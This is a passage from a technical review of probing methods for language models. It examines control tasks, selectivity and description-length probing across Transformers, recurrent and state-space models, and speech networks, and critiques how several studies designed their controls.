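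Control accuracy thus depends on both the probe's capacity and how readable word identity is. Removing a model's training can make word identity more or less readable. The reset GPT-2 had much lower control accuracy than the trained one, while the untrained ELMo had higher control accuracy than the trained one. One likely reason is that the untrained ELMo network still received ELMo's trained word vectors, whereas Li and colleagues randomised all of GPT-2. But the models also differ in architecture, and the probes received different amounts of training, so the two studies do not establish the cause.

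This matters when applying the method to new architectures. If the same probe gets 95 per cent of the real tags right on two models, but control accuracy is 60 per cent on one and 80 on the other, the selectivities are 35 and 15. The second model may represent grammar just as well but keep each word's identity in a form the probe can read more easily. Such differences are plausible because a recurrent model has to carry earlier words in the same state as the current one, while a Transformer can access them through its attention heads.

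Within one architecture, the problem can be small. Wang and colleagues found that control scores changed very little while Pythia models trained, so selectivity mostly followed the score on the real task. They took the steepest rise in selectivity as the point when each of 12 properties became readable, and compared that point with the timing of another change in the model. Using the raw score instead shifted the tally of these comparisons by one property in each of two models. For two properties, dependency length and depth, selectivity was negative at every checkpoint but rose steadily as the models trained, so a negative value evidently did not mean that the model was learning nothing about them.

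Shuffling labels across whole sequences, as in *Refit the Probe* (2026), keeps control accuracy at its baseline in every architecture tested, so it can't show how readable word identity is. Because control tasks rely on word identity, they also suit only some probing tasks. In a review, Belinkov considers them well suited to properties of words but finds it "less clear" how to apply them to properties of sentences. He adds that several studies ranked representations in the same order whichever probe they used, and that selectivity can reverse such an order.

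### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, try to avoid the choice between weak and strong probes by measuring how much effort a probe needs. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the word vectors, but only Alice has the tags. She wants to send him the tags in as few bits as possible. If the probe gives a tag probability *p*, sending that tag takes −log₂ *p* bits, so she needs fewer bits when the probe predicts well.

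Bob doesn't have Alice's probe, so the cost of the probe has to count too. In the online code, Alice first sends a small block of *t*₁ tags without any prediction, at log₂ *K* bits each for *K* possible tags. Both of them train the same probe on that block, and she uses it to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the tags. The total is

*L* = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σ log₂ *p*(each later tag, from the probe trained on the blocks before it)

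A probe that learns quickly from a few examples gives a short code. In a second version, the variational code, the code length directly includes the description of the probe's weights, and training removes units the probe doesn't need.

Voita and Titov applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's MLP-2 on ELMo. Without any prediction, the 950,028 training tags would cost about 5.2 million bits. These are the results for the online code:

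| ELMo layer | Real accuracy | Control accuracy | Real tags, kilobits | Control tags, kilobits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| First | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Second | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At the input layer, accuracy is higher on the arbitrary control tags than on the real tags, but the code for the control tags is 1.7 times as long. (The paper says that codes for control tags are at least twice as long, which is true only of the other two layers.) With the variational code, the probe also ends up larger for control tags. On the first layer, its two hidden layers of 1,000 units shrank to 55 and 35 units for real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for control tags.

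Description length is also more stable than accuracy. In all ten probe settings tested at the input layer, it was shorter for the real tags than for the control, while accuracy was higher on the control in eight. This addresses the practical complaint that selectivity varies greatly with the size of the probe. The method is still in use, for example in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025).

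Description length does not isolate the probe, however. The control code grows from 302 kilobits at the input layer to 717 at the second layer. The probe and labels are the same at both layers, so the growth must come from the representation. Voita and Titov expected this, because word identity gets harder to recover in higher layers. The measure also depends on some arbitrary choices. Pimentel and colleagues point out that the variational code depends on prior assumptions about the weights, which a researcher could adjust to favour a particular probe. Hewitt and colleagues add that someone still has to choose a family of probes.

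Comparisons with untrained networks give mostly consistent results. For part of speech on ELMo's first layer, with a different dataset and probe, the online code was 192 kilobits with trained weights and 294 with random ones, although accuracy differed by only 2.1 points. Voita and Titov report longer codes for the random network in general, but for coreference on the second layer, their variational code was slightly shorter with random weights (54.3 kilobits against 56.8). The online code for the same task was longer with random weights (65 kilobits against 55).

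### What survives of the objections

The objection about ambiguous words limits what a researcher can conclude from a 2019 control task. High selectivity makes it less likely that the probe memorised a word list, but it doesn't show that the model used context to disambiguate "love". Conditional probing addresses that question more directly. The control task is meant to measure memorisation, so it isn't a flaw that a lookup table can solve it perfectly.

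The argument for using the strongest possible probe holds only if the goal is to estimate mutual information, which is the same for a trained model as for a random one that keeps its inputs distinct. Otherwise, the argument is only a reason not to choose a probe for selectivity alone, since a weak probe can miss information that the model has.

The finding that control accuracy depends on the representation holds up fully. Selectivity is still largely usable for comparing classifiers trained on the same vectors, as Hewitt and Liang did in most of their experiments. A difference in selectivity between two architectures is much harder to interpret. It may come from grammar, from how easily word identity can be decoded, or from both, and these can't be told apart once control accuracy has been subtracted.

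## Evidence from tasks other than syntax

Most of the control tasks described so far concern grammar, but four recent studies used control tasks when probing Transformers for other properties. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* probed BERT-base and Sheared-Llama (1.3 billion parameters) for word meaning. *Cosine Misleads* (Zhang, Fang and Liang, 2026) probed versions of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which reads images and text, for the answers to multiple-choice questions. Wang and colleagues probed two Pythia models for word frequencies, names, and classes of nouns and verbs. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* probed LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B for whether a hidden state from the model's written reasoning leads to the right answer. None of the four studies probed for sentiment, factual knowledge, truthfulness or inference.

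A control can reveal memorisation only if a probe could learn it, and several of these could not be learned.

| Models | Property | What received a random label | Could a probe learn the control? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-base, Sheared-Llama | Word meaning, in five tasks | Not specified | Probably not | Control scores mostly near chance |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Answer to a question about an image | Each question | No | Selectivity above 25 points in one place, under 10 in another |
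| Pythia-410M and 1B | Word frequencies | Each word, pair or triple | No | Control *R*² below zero, so selectivity exceeds the real score |
| Pythia-410M and 1B | Names, noun classes, verb classes | Each word type | Yes | For names, selectivity follows the real score |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B | Success of a reasoning state | Each position in the reasoning | Yes | Average selectivity 0.221 and 0.197 |
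| LLaMA 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B | Success of a reasoning state | Each state, by shuffling the real labels within a position | Partly | Average selectivity 0.284 and 0.263 |

### Word meaning in BERT and Sheared-Llama

One of the five word-meaning tasks uses five-word sentences of the form "The farmer sold the chair". A probe takes the vector of any one of the five words and predicts whether the subject is animate. This tests how far information about the subject spreads to the other words.

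The table gives accuracy on the real labels, on the control labels, and on the real labels when the model receives the probed word without its sentence. Word 2 is the subject.

| Probed word | BERT, real | BERT, control | BERT, word alone | Sheared-Llama, real | Sheared-Llama, control | Sheared-Llama, word alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 94.2 | 51.8 | 50.7 | 54.7 | 49.7 | 48.2 |
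| 2 | 100.0 | 49.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 52.0 | 100.0 |
| 3 | 96.6 | 52.9 | 51.9 | 99.4 | 49.0 | 49.1 |
| 4 | 94.4 | 51.9 | 50.7 | 99.6 | 53.0 | 48.2 |
| 5 | 94.4 | 52.0 | 52.7 | 94.3 | 51.0 | 49.9 |

A control that assigns each noun a random label should be easiest to learn at word 2, because the subject's own vector identifies the noun. But control accuracy there is about 50 per cent, which is chance level.

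The most likely explanation for the low control score is that each sentence had its own random label, which puts the control ceiling at chance. Another possible explanation is that few nouns occur in both the 4,000 training sentences and the 1,000 test sentences. A third is that the probe, whose hidden layers have only 20 and 10 units, did not memorise the arbitrary labels in the training it had. The low score would be evidence about the probe only in this third case.

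The results for telicity suggest that the control may miss much of what the verb alone contributes. A verb phrase is telic if it describes an event with a natural end point, such as building a house, and atelic if it doesn't, such as sleeping. The probe on BERT scored 82.9 per cent on the real labels, and 74.8 when BERT received the verb without its sentence. If guessing gets half the answers right, the verb alone accounts for about three quarters of the probe's advantage over guessing. Yet the probe scored only 51.7 on the control, which would seem to show that word identity contributes almost nothing. Some of the verb's contribution may come from features that BERT gives to similar verbs, not from memorised labels, but the control can't separate the two.

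The single-word test is more informative about animacy. A probe on BERT's vector for word 3, the verb, performs close to chance when BERT receives the verb alone, but is right 96.6 per cent of the time when BERT receives the whole sentence. The verb's vector must therefore contain information about the subject that came from the context.

That information could still be the subject's identity rather than its animacy. The vector for "sold" might encode "farmer", and the probe might have learned from its training labels that farmers are animate. A control could test this by giving each subject noun one random label, which stays the same whichever word's vector the probe reads. If the probe on "sold" did well on this control, that would show that the vector contains the noun's identity, which the probe could use to memorise labels.

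Sheared-Llama's results for word 1 show that selectivity can reach 5 points without meaning anything. This model reads from left to right, so its vector for the first word can't contain information about the subject, yet the probe scores 54.7 on the real labels and 49.7 on the control. The probe on the larger Llama 2 also scores exactly 54.7 on the real labels, which is what would happen if both probes always gave the more common answer.

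*Learning to Look at the Other Side* reports significantly lower accuracy on the control across all five tasks, but the Word-in-Context results don't all fit this description. This task asks whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, and the probe receives a combination of the word's two vectors. When the probe received the absolute difference between the vectors, Sheared-Llama scored 56.8 per cent on the real labels and 56.1 on the control, or 159 correct answers against 157 out of 280 test pairs. BERT showed a larger gap, 61.8 per cent against 50.4, when the probe received the cosine similarity of the vectors. The claim of high selectivity therefore depends on the model and on how the researchers combine the vectors.

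### Answers to questions about images

Some models that process images produce a few extra vectors, called latents, before they answer. Training pushes these latents towards the vectors of the relevant part of the image so that they carry visual information into the answer. Zhang and colleagues trained five versions of Qwen2.5-VL-3B with variations on this method, then used linear probes to test whether the answer letter could be read from the state that produces the answer or from the latent that the model feeds back into itself.

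They tested the probes on 191 questions from V*Bench, a benchmark that asks about details in cluttered scenes. They used five-fold cross-validation, which trains a probe on four fifths of the questions, tests it on the rest, and repeats this until every question has been tested once. For the control, they assigned each question a fixed random letter from A to D and retrained the probes.

This control doesn't measure how much a probe can memorise. Zhang and colleagues attribute any above-chance score on it to the probe's capacity, but capacity can't help because no question appears in both the training and test parts of a fold. A linear probe can probably fit any set of letters on the training questions, since each vector has 2,048 numbers and each fold has only about 153 training questions. It would still get only about a quarter of the test questions right.

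Its selectivity is accuracy minus about 25 points, which is too small a correction even for guessing. The correct answer is A for 71 of the questions, B for 70, C for 27 and D for 23, so always answering A gets 37.2 per cent right. On the control, where every letter is equally likely, always answering A gets about 25 per cent right. A probe that has learned only the most common answer could therefore have a selectivity of 12 points. Drawing the control letters from the real frequencies, as Hewitt and Liang do, would have removed most of this advantage.

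The table gives the accuracies of probes on the real answers. The last column subtracts 37.2 from the accuracy at the answer state.

| Version of the model | Question tokens | Latent fed back | Answer state | Lead over always answering A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 54.4 | 32.5 | 69.1 | 31.9 |
| Noise added during training | 57.5 | 41.9 | 66.0 | 28.8 |
| No matching to the image after midway | 62.2 | 33.0 | 64.9 | 27.7 |
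| Latents in two stages | 47.0 | 35.6 | 50.2 | 13.0 |
| Latents in three stages | 43.9 | 34.6 | 48.7 | 11.5 |

Zhang and colleagues report a selectivity above 25 points at the answer state for all five versions, but the two staged versions beat the better baseline by only 13.0 and 11.5 points. The main conclusion still holds, because the answer is easier to read at the answer state in every version, and four of the five latents do worse than always answering A. A test without probes also supports this conclusion. Zhang and colleagues set the latents to zero, added noise to them or replaced them with another question's latents, and the models' accuracy changed by about four points at most.

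The column for question tokens comes from a more demanding baseline than the random letters, which the answer state was almost certain to beat. In this baseline, the probe reads the average of the model's states over the question. In the third version, it came within 2.7 points of the probe at the answer state, and the standard errors of the two accuracies are 3.5 and 2.4 points. The wording of a question may reveal part of the answer, or the question's states may already contain information from the image.

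### Word frequencies in Pythia

Five of the 12 properties that Wang and colleagues studied are the word statistics, for which the control assigns a random value to each type (a word, pair or triple). For these five, they also split the data so that no type appears in both the training set and the test set. The share of test items whose type was seen in training, *r*, is therefore 0, and a probe can't use memorized values on the test set.

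The control scores were below zero at every stage of Pythia's training. This is possible because *R*² drops below zero when a probe does worse than always predicting the average. Let *y* be the true value and *ŷ* the prediction. If the two are unrelated and have the same average, then

*R*² = 1 − (Var(*y*) + Var(*ŷ*)) / Var(*y*) = −Var(*ŷ*) / Var(*y*)

The more the useless predictions vary, the lower the score. If their standard deviation is half that of the true values, *R*² is −0.25. A probe that scores 0.60 on the real task would then have a selectivity of 0.85.

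This reverses the usual meaning of selectivity. In the 2019 method, a probe that memorises more gets a higher control score and therefore a lower selectivity. Here, a probe that fits the random training values more closely tends to make more variable predictions on the test set, which push its control score further below zero and raise its selectivity. This matters little for Wang and colleagues' main purpose, because they compare stages of training and the control scores hardly change between them. But a researcher who used these selectivities to choose between probes might pick the one that memorises more.

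The separation of types does prevent a probe from using a memorised list of pairs or triples, just as separate word lists did in the letter-counting study. It doesn't prevent a shortcut through single words, since every word in a test pair or triple also occurs in the training set. For a word *w* after a word *v*, the log-probability has two parts:

log *p*(*w* | *v*) = log *p*(*w*) + PMI(*w*; *v*)

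Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the log-probability of *w* given *v* minus the log-probability of *w*. A probe can predict the first term from *w* alone, because common words tend to be likely after most other words. A control that gives each pair a random value doesn't measure this shortcut.

Wang and colleagues deal with it by probing PMI separately. These are the best scores at any layer of the fully trained Pythia-1B:

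| Statistic | *R*² |
| --- | --- |
| Log-probability of a word | 0.886 |
| Log-probability given the previous word | 0.824 |
| PMI with the previous word | 0.625 |
| Log-probability given the previous two words | 0.764 |
| PMI with the word two places back, given the word between | 0.179 |

For triples, most of what the probe could predict came from the shorter context. The part that depends on the earliest word scores only 0.179, so Pythia's states carry less information about three-word sequences than the score of 0.764 might suggest. The control would not have shown this difference.

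### Names and word classes in Pythia

Wang and colleagues also probed for the type of a name (person, organisation or place), for 12 classes of noun and for 9 classes of verb, such as verbs of motion. In these tasks the training and test sets share word types, so a probe can learn the control task by memorising a label for each word. These tasks follow the 2019 method more closely than any other non-syntactic tasks in the four studies.

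Wang and colleagues simplify the task to avoid the problem of names that span several words, such as "New York". They keep only words that belong to names and have the probe classify each word separately, so it doesn't need to find where a name begins or ends. The control task recipe then works without changes, but the result covers only part of what a system for recognising names has to do.

For names, as for many of their properties, selectivity follows the score on the real task during training, so it can be used to track a single model. But high selectivity for names doesn't show that the model represents what kind of thing a name refers to. A place name such as "London" usually has the same label wherever it occurs, so a probe can also do well on the real task by memorising words.

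Wang and colleagues explain that selectivity was negative for dependency length and depth because the control was easier than the real task. A word's identity is easy to read from Pythia's vectors, while length and depth depend more on the sentence around it. Other properties that depend on context could have the same problem. A probe for sarcasm could have negative selectivity, for example, since the same word can be sarcastic in one sentence and sincere in another. Wang and colleagues advise caution in interpreting such cases.

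In an extra experiment on subject-verb agreement, Wang and colleagues used a simpler way to measure a shortcut. A probe reads Pythia-410M's state just before a verb and predicts whether the verb will be singular or plural. The control task assigns random labels according to the last token before the verb. They also built a baseline that predicts the most common real label for that token. The baseline was right 84.7 per cent of the time, compared with about 93 per cent for the probe and 66.9 per cent for always choosing whichever of singular or plural is more common. The probe's lead over that constant choice is about 26 points, but the baseline gains about 18 of those points from the last token alone.

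The baseline is probably so strong because the researchers chose sentences in which one to four nouns between the subject and verb differ from the subject in number. If the last token is a plural noun, the subject is therefore likely to be singular. Random labels can show whether a probe can memorise last tokens, but measuring how much that would help requires the real labels. The same baseline would suit many semantic tasks, as long as the researcher can name the feature to look up.

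### Reasoning states and their position

The chain-of-thought probes predict whether copying a state into a run without written reasoning will succeed. They cover 25 tasks, from arithmetic to film recommendations. The shortcut to rule out is predicting success from the state's position alone.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* uses two controls for this shortcut. The first, the origin control, follows the 2019 recipe but assigns random labels by position instead of word type. For example, all states at position 30 get the same label, whatever the question. The proportion of labels marked successful is the same as in the real task. The researchers split the data by question, so most positions occur in both the training and test sets, and a probe that read position perfectly could solve the control.

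The second control, the within-position control described earlier, shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. The best a probe can do on it is rank states by the success rate of their position.

That makes the maximum score on the second control much lower. Suppose states succeed 20 per cent of the time in the first half of the reasoning and 10 per cent in the second, and the halves contain equally many states. A probe that always identified the correct half would have an AUROC of only 0.60, because it couldn't separate successful states from failed ones within each half. A low score on this control can therefore mean either that the probe can't read position or that position does little to predict success.

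The table gives average AUROCs and the AUROCs for some of the more informative tasks. The control scores for single tasks are the real scores minus the reported selectivities.

| Task and model | Real labels | Origin control | Within-position control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of 25 tasks, LLaMA | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Average of 25 tasks, Qwen | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |
| Multistep arithmetic, LLaMA | 0.879 | 0.747 | 0.699 |
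| Tracking three shuffled objects, Qwen | 0.802 | 0.711 | 0.532 |
| Geometric shapes, Qwen | 0.928 | 0.597 | 0.527 |
| Causal judgement, Qwen | 0.524 | 0.545 | 0.482 |

These controls were informative because their scores rose well above chance where the shortcut was available. In multistep arithmetic, a probe could reach 0.699 from position alone, so position may account for a sizeable part of the real score of 0.879. Both controls were needed to show that, when Qwen tracks shuffled objects, the probe can read position fairly well (0.711) but position hardly helps to predict success (0.532).

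The origin control may still understate how well a probe can use position. Its random labels vary irregularly from one position to the next, so a linear probe may not be able to fit them, as with the random labels for word length discussed earlier. The within-position control avoids this problem because it keeps the real success rates, including any steady decline. The higher average selectivities of 0.284 and 0.263 are therefore the better estimate of what the probes extract besides position.

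All 50 probes beat this control, but the smallest selectivity, 0.042 for Qwen on causal judgement, means little. The real score is 0.524, with a standard deviation of 0.053 across test folds, and the selectivity is positive mainly because the control happened to score below chance.

Both controls deal only with position, so a probe could still use other shortcuts. A state just before the model writes its final answer may succeed because the model is already about to produce that answer. A probe might recognise such states from the current or next token, and it would then beat both controls. Shuffling the real labels among states at the same token, instead of the same position, would test part of this explanation.

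The researchers also tested each probe on the 24 tasks it was not trained on. They left out the origin control because its random labels are unrelated from one task to another, so no probe could predict them. The within-position control can still carry over between tasks, since early states may succeed more often in both. It scored only 0.518 for LLaMA and 0.507 for Qwen, while the real probes averaged 0.663 and 0.630. The real probe scored higher in 581 of the 600 pairs of tasks for LLaMA and in 587 for Qwen, so the probes seem to detect something the tasks share besides position.

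The chain-of-thought study checked whether a control could work before relying on it. Wang and colleagues partly checked theirs, by explaining why their word-frequency controls could not reward memorisation and why some selectivities were negative. The studies of word meaning and of questions about images ran controls and took low scores on them as evidence that the probes were selective, but did not show that less selective probes would have scored higher.

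## Evidence from models other than Transformers

The four studies of non-syntactic properties all probed Transformers, and research on syntax is concentrated on an even narrower set of models. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 articles on syntax in Transformer language models. BERT accounts for 30 per cent of the 3,074 results collected, and BERT and its variants together account for 58 per cent. Most of the articles (69 per cent) tested only English, and 91 per cent included it. The review excluded recurrent models, so it doesn't measure how much work exists on them.

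The 2019 method requires only a vector for each word, but Ma and colleagues used the 2023 control data in a way that also requires a score for each pair of words. LSTMs and state-space models do not produce such scores directly. Mamba, the best-known state-space model, processes a text in order and updates a running state, as an LSTM does. Its update is linear in the previous state, with coefficients that depend on the current word.

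### Choosing a vector in Mamba

Mamba produces several vectors for each word, and probing results can depend on which one is used. Its running state is a table of *D* × *N* numbers, which each layer condenses into an output of *D* numbers. *Lost in State Space* (2026) probed a frozen Mamba on five language tasks. Probes on the raw final state always predicted the most common class, with all three random seeds. Pretrained Mamba-130M gave unrelated sentences nearly parallel vectors, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9999.

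A control task would not explain a failure like this, because a probe that has learned only the most common class will also do badly on random labels, whether the state lacks the information or the probe can't extract it.

*Refit the Probe* reports that a Mamba block returns its own output separately from the running total of earlier blocks, and the vector after the block is the sum of the two. A researcher who saves only the running total is reading the model one block too early. The error relative to the correct vector was 0.31 in the middle of the model and over 0.90 at either end. Comparing Mamba and a Transformer "at the same layer" could therefore mean comparing different stages of processing.

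### Word-type controls on ELMo and three Transformers

Hewitt and Liang and Voita and Titov had already run control tasks on ELMo, which is recurrent. In *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) applied Hewitt and Liang's 2019 method to ELMo and three Transformers, BERT, XLNet and T-ELMo (a Transformer counterpart of ELMo). They trained linear probes on part-of-speech tagging, chunking (marking the boundaries of simple phrases), CCG supertagging (labelling how each word can combine with its neighbours) and semantic tagging. Semantic tagging goes beyond syntax and labels words by meaning, for example as locations or events.

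Durrani and colleagues first trained each probe on all of a model's layers together. They then ranked the neurons (single numbers in the vectors) by their weights in the probe, and retrained it on the smallest set that kept accuracy within about half a point of the original. The table gives selectivities.

| Task | ELMo, all | T-ELMo, all | BERT, all | XLNet, all | ELMo, selected | T-ELMo, selected |
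| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Part of speech | 19.82 | 22.65 | 14.45 | 23.49 | 38.51 | 37.31 |
| Semantic tags | 11.18 | 12.78 | 5.77 | 14.03 | 32.28 | 23.87 |
| Chunking | 18.13 | 24.42 | 16.30 | 22.77 | 26.21 | 30.95 |
| CCG supertags | 11.48 | 11.99 | 7.33 | 14.02 | 17.88 | 18.32 |

When the probes used all neurons, their control accuracy ranged from 69 to 86 per cent, so they could learn the control task for every model and task, including semantic tagging. This experiment gives the clearest evidence that control tasks work on both a recurrent model and a Transformer, and that they work outside syntax when each word has one label.

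The selectivities show no general difference between recurrent models and Transformers. ELMo's selectivity falls between those of BERT and XLNet on all four tasks. BERT and XLNet have the same number of neurons, but their selectivities on part of speech differ by 9 points, compared with 2.8 points for ELMo and T-ELMo.

ELMo and T-ELMo are the natural pair to compare, but ELMo provides 3,072 neurons and T-ELMo 7,168. With all neurons, T-ELMo is more selective on every task. With selected neurons, ELMo is more selective on part of speech and semantic tags. On semantic tags, the selected set contains 307 neurons for ELMo and 716 for T-ELMo, which makes it easier for the T-ELMo probe to memorise. The reversal may therefore come from the number of neurons rather than the architecture.

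The input layers also complicate the comparison, because the combined vectors include them and they come before any recurrence or attention. A probe can read word identity from these layers, so we may learn little from the control scores about what the later layers do with it.

The CCG results for this pair also look doubtful. Subtracting selectivity from accuracy gives a control accuracy of 79.71 for both models with all neurons, and 73.07 for both with selected neurons. Separately trained probes are unlikely to match exactly twice, so the same control scores may have been entered for both models by mistake.

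### Shuffled answers in *Refit the Probe*

*Refit the Probe* compares architectures under more uniform conditions. It trains small four-layer models on artificial sequences of 40 symbols. The Transformer, Mamba and Mamba-2 versions each have about 830,000 parameters, and there are also two recurrent networks, an LSTM and a GRU. The models learn three tasks, each with an answer at every position:

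- **Parity:** whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even.
- ***S*₃:** the arrangement of three objects after a series of swaps and rotations, with six possible answers.
- **Dyck:** how many brackets are currently open, with 11 possible answers.

The study's control assigns the whole series of answers for one sequence to another sequence. For example, it might swap the running parity of 1011 (1, 1, 0, 1) with that of 0110 (0, 1, 0, 0). This preserves how common each answer is at each position and how the answers change along a sequence, but removes their connection with the symbols. The study repeated the shuffle ten times across three model seeds. The baseline in the table is the accuracy achievable from position alone.

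| Task | Baseline | Control, range of averages | Real answers, best layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parity | 50.00 | 49.80 to 50.20 | 99.97 to 100 |
| Dyck | 24.23 | 24.15 to 24.32 | 100 |
| *S*₃ | 17.71 | 17.47 to 17.88 | 93.83 for the Transformer, otherwise near 100 |

The appendix with these results doesn't list the architectures it covers, but the experiments around it compare Transformers with Mamba.

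The control rules out some artefacts. With 11 possible answers, uniform guessing on Dyck would be right 9 per cent of the time, but a probe given only the position can reach 24 per cent, because few brackets can be open near the start. The real probes score far above 24 per cent. The control might also expose a faulty data split. If positions from one sequence appeared in both the training and test sets, a probe could use the similarity between neighbouring answers to beat the baseline.

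This control does not measure memorisation. There are about 1.1 trillion possible strings of 40 binary symbols, and the models were trained on 50,000, so a test sequence will almost never have occurred in training. Even if it had, its control answers would come from a different sequence. A probe with a perfect memory would therefore score no higher than the baseline, whichever model it was applied to. Equal control scores for a Transformer and Mamba follow from this design and don't show that a probe can recover the inputs equally well from both.

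Using the 2019 method unchanged would not help either. Parity has only two symbols, so a probe would have only two random labels to learn, and any probe that could read the current symbol would score perfectly. A more useful control might give each combination of the last eight symbols its own random label. All 256 combinations would recur often, and the score would depend on how well the vector preserved recent input.

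### Shortcuts that the shuffle misses

The number of brackets still open is the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones. A linear probe can compute it from a vector that holds those two counts, so a perfect score on Dyck doesn't show that the model tracks nesting. Shuffling the answers breaks their link to the counts as well as to nesting, so the control can't detect this shortcut.

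*Refit the Probe* addresses the problem through its choice of test data. A follow-up uses two types of bracket. Just after a closing bracket, the probe predicts the type of the innermost bracket still open. The study includes only cases where that bracket opened at least eight symbols earlier. Predictions from the current symbol or from position are at chance, but a probe given only symbol counts is 75.5 per cent accurate. The study therefore built a test set matched on those counts and on the last four symbols, which holds all these baselines at exactly 50 per cent.

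When the models had learned to predict the bracket type, a probe at the third of the four layers scored 96.1 per cent on this set for the Transformer and 80.4 per cent for Mamba. When they had learned to predict only the number of open brackets, the scores were 54.3 and 50.3 per cent. Because the data are matched, counts and recent symbols cannot explain the difference between the architectures. This control targets known shortcuts and works on both architectures without random labels. By the last layer, the probe scored 100 per cent for both models trained on bracket type, so the architectures differ in the layer at which the information becomes readable.

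Differences in training can also look like differences between architectures. In a first test with models of 1.4 billion parameters, a probe scored near chance on one Pythia run and 80.8 per cent on a Mamba run, but the two models had not learned the task equally well. When compared at the point where each first reached a fixed accuracy on the task, the probe scores were 84.4 per cent for Pythia and 84.9 per cent for Mamba. At the end of training, they were 85.6 and 87.1 per cent.

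The study also included hybrids that alternate attention and state-space blocks, but it gives no separate control scores for them. In four-layer hybrids, probe performance on the third layer depended on whether the top block was an attention or a state-space block. This pattern recurred with new random seeds but not in six-layer hybrids.

### Speech networks

In *What do End-to-End Speech Models Learn about Speaker, Language and Channel Information?*, Chowdhury, Durrani and Ali (2023) ran control tasks on two convolutional speech networks (CNNs) and two speech Transformers. CNNs combine neighbouring stretches of the signal and have neither attention heads nor a running state. One CNN was trained to identify Arabic dialects and the other to recognise speakers. Linear probes predicted the speaker's gender, the language, the dialect and the type of recording channel from one averaged vector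 per utterance. The control task gave each utterance a random label.

The table gives control accuracies, calculated as real accuracy minus selectivity. The second column shows the accuracy of always predicting the most common real label.

| Property (number of labels) | Most common label | Dialect CNN | Speaker CNN | Small Transformer | Large Transformer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gender (2) | 56.7 | 55.4 | 29.5 | 46.3 | 25.6 |
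| Language (7) | 15.0 | 10.3 | 6.8 | 16.2 | 14.5 |
| Dialect (5) | 23.1 | 18.9 | 22.2 | 23.3 | 20.0 |
| Channel (3) | 32.1 | 30.1 | 7.9 | 18.6 | 12.8 |

Chowdhury and colleagues take the high selectivities as evidence that the probes did not merely memorise. But recorded utterances don't repeat, so even a probe that memorised its training data could only score about chance on the control task.

Some of the control-task scores also appear to be below chance. With two equally common random labels, a probe that has learned nothing should be right about half the time, so even a probe that predicts gender perfectly should have a selectivity of only about 50 points. The reported selectivities for gender are 67.3 for the speaker CNN and 72.5 for the large Transformer. One possible cause is that the control labels had different proportions in the training and test sets. The paper says only that the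 random labels kept the original proportions in the training set.

Because of these control scores, the selectivities can't be used to compare architectures. The two CNNs share a design and predict gender with 98.2 and 96.8 per cent accuracy, but their selectivities differ by 24.5 points. The separation of speakers is better evidence against memorisation, because no speaker in the gender test set appears in the training set and a probe therefore can't succeed by recognising a voice and remembering its label. A control for the other properties could give each speaker or recording one random label, as long as the same speakers or recordings occurred in both the training and test sets.

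No published study appears to compare a Transformer with a non-Transformer of matched size and training on the same task with the same learnable control. Durrani and colleagues used a learnable control on models of different sizes, and *Refit the Probe* matched its models more closely but used a control that no probe could learn. No control tasks appear to have been published for RWKV, a recurrent alternative to Transformers, or for vision networks without attention.

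### Substitutes for attention heads

To use the 2023 control data on an LSTM or Mamba, a researcher would need another way to score the link between two words, such as "members" and "introduced". At least three methods might work.

| Substitute | What it measures | What a researcher could rank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Masking | How much one word's state changes when the model runs without the other word | Layers or single neurons |
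| Gradients | How strongly one word's state responds to a tiny change in the other word's input vector | Layers or single neurons |
| Derived attention | The weight of an earlier word in a later word's output, within one layer | Channels in Mamba, heads in Mamba-2 |

No published study appears to have combined any of them with corrupted or mislabelled sentences.

Masking, which Ma and colleagues' leave-one-out method also uses, captures every route by which one word affects another. But in a model that reads from left to right, masking "introduced" can't change the state at "members", which comes earlier, so the researcher would have to mask "members" and measure the change at "introduced". If the running state fades quickly, the nearest words will tend to have the largest effect regardless of the grammar, so a fixed-position baseline would be essential.

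Gradients can be computed in any network trained by gradient descent, but they describe only the effect of very small changes. When a gate in an LSTM is almost fully open or closed, a tiny change has hardly any effect, even if removing a word would change the state considerably. Gradients can also shrink over long distances, which favours nearby words.

The third substitute comes from Mamba's own equations. If *xₜ* is the input at word *t*, *hₜ* the state and *yₜ* the output, then

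*hₜ* = *Aₜhₜ₋₁* + *Bₜxₜ* and *yₜ* = *Cₜhₜ*

Substituting each state into the next shows how much an earlier word *j* contributes to the output at word *i*:

weight of *j* at *i* = *Cᵢ* *Aᵢ* *Aᵢ₋₁* … *Aⱼ₊₁* *Bⱼ*

For example, if *B* and *C* are 1 and *A* is always 0.9, the previous word has a weight of 0.9, and a word ten places back has a weight of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. In Mamba the coefficients depend on the words, so the weights change from sentence to sentence, as attention weights do.

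*The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (2024) compared such matrices from Mamba-130M with the attention matrices of Pythia-160M and found that they looked similar. In both models, links between distant words appeared in the deeper layers. *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (2024) extended the approach to RWKV and to Griffin, another recurrent design. These comparisons are visual and don't show that any matrix links verbs to their subjects.

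Unlike attention weights, the derived weights can also be negative and need not add up to 1, which affects how they are ranked. Both papers plotted absolute values for the non-Transformer models, but a researcher choosing the strongest link would have to decide whether a large negative weight counts as strong.

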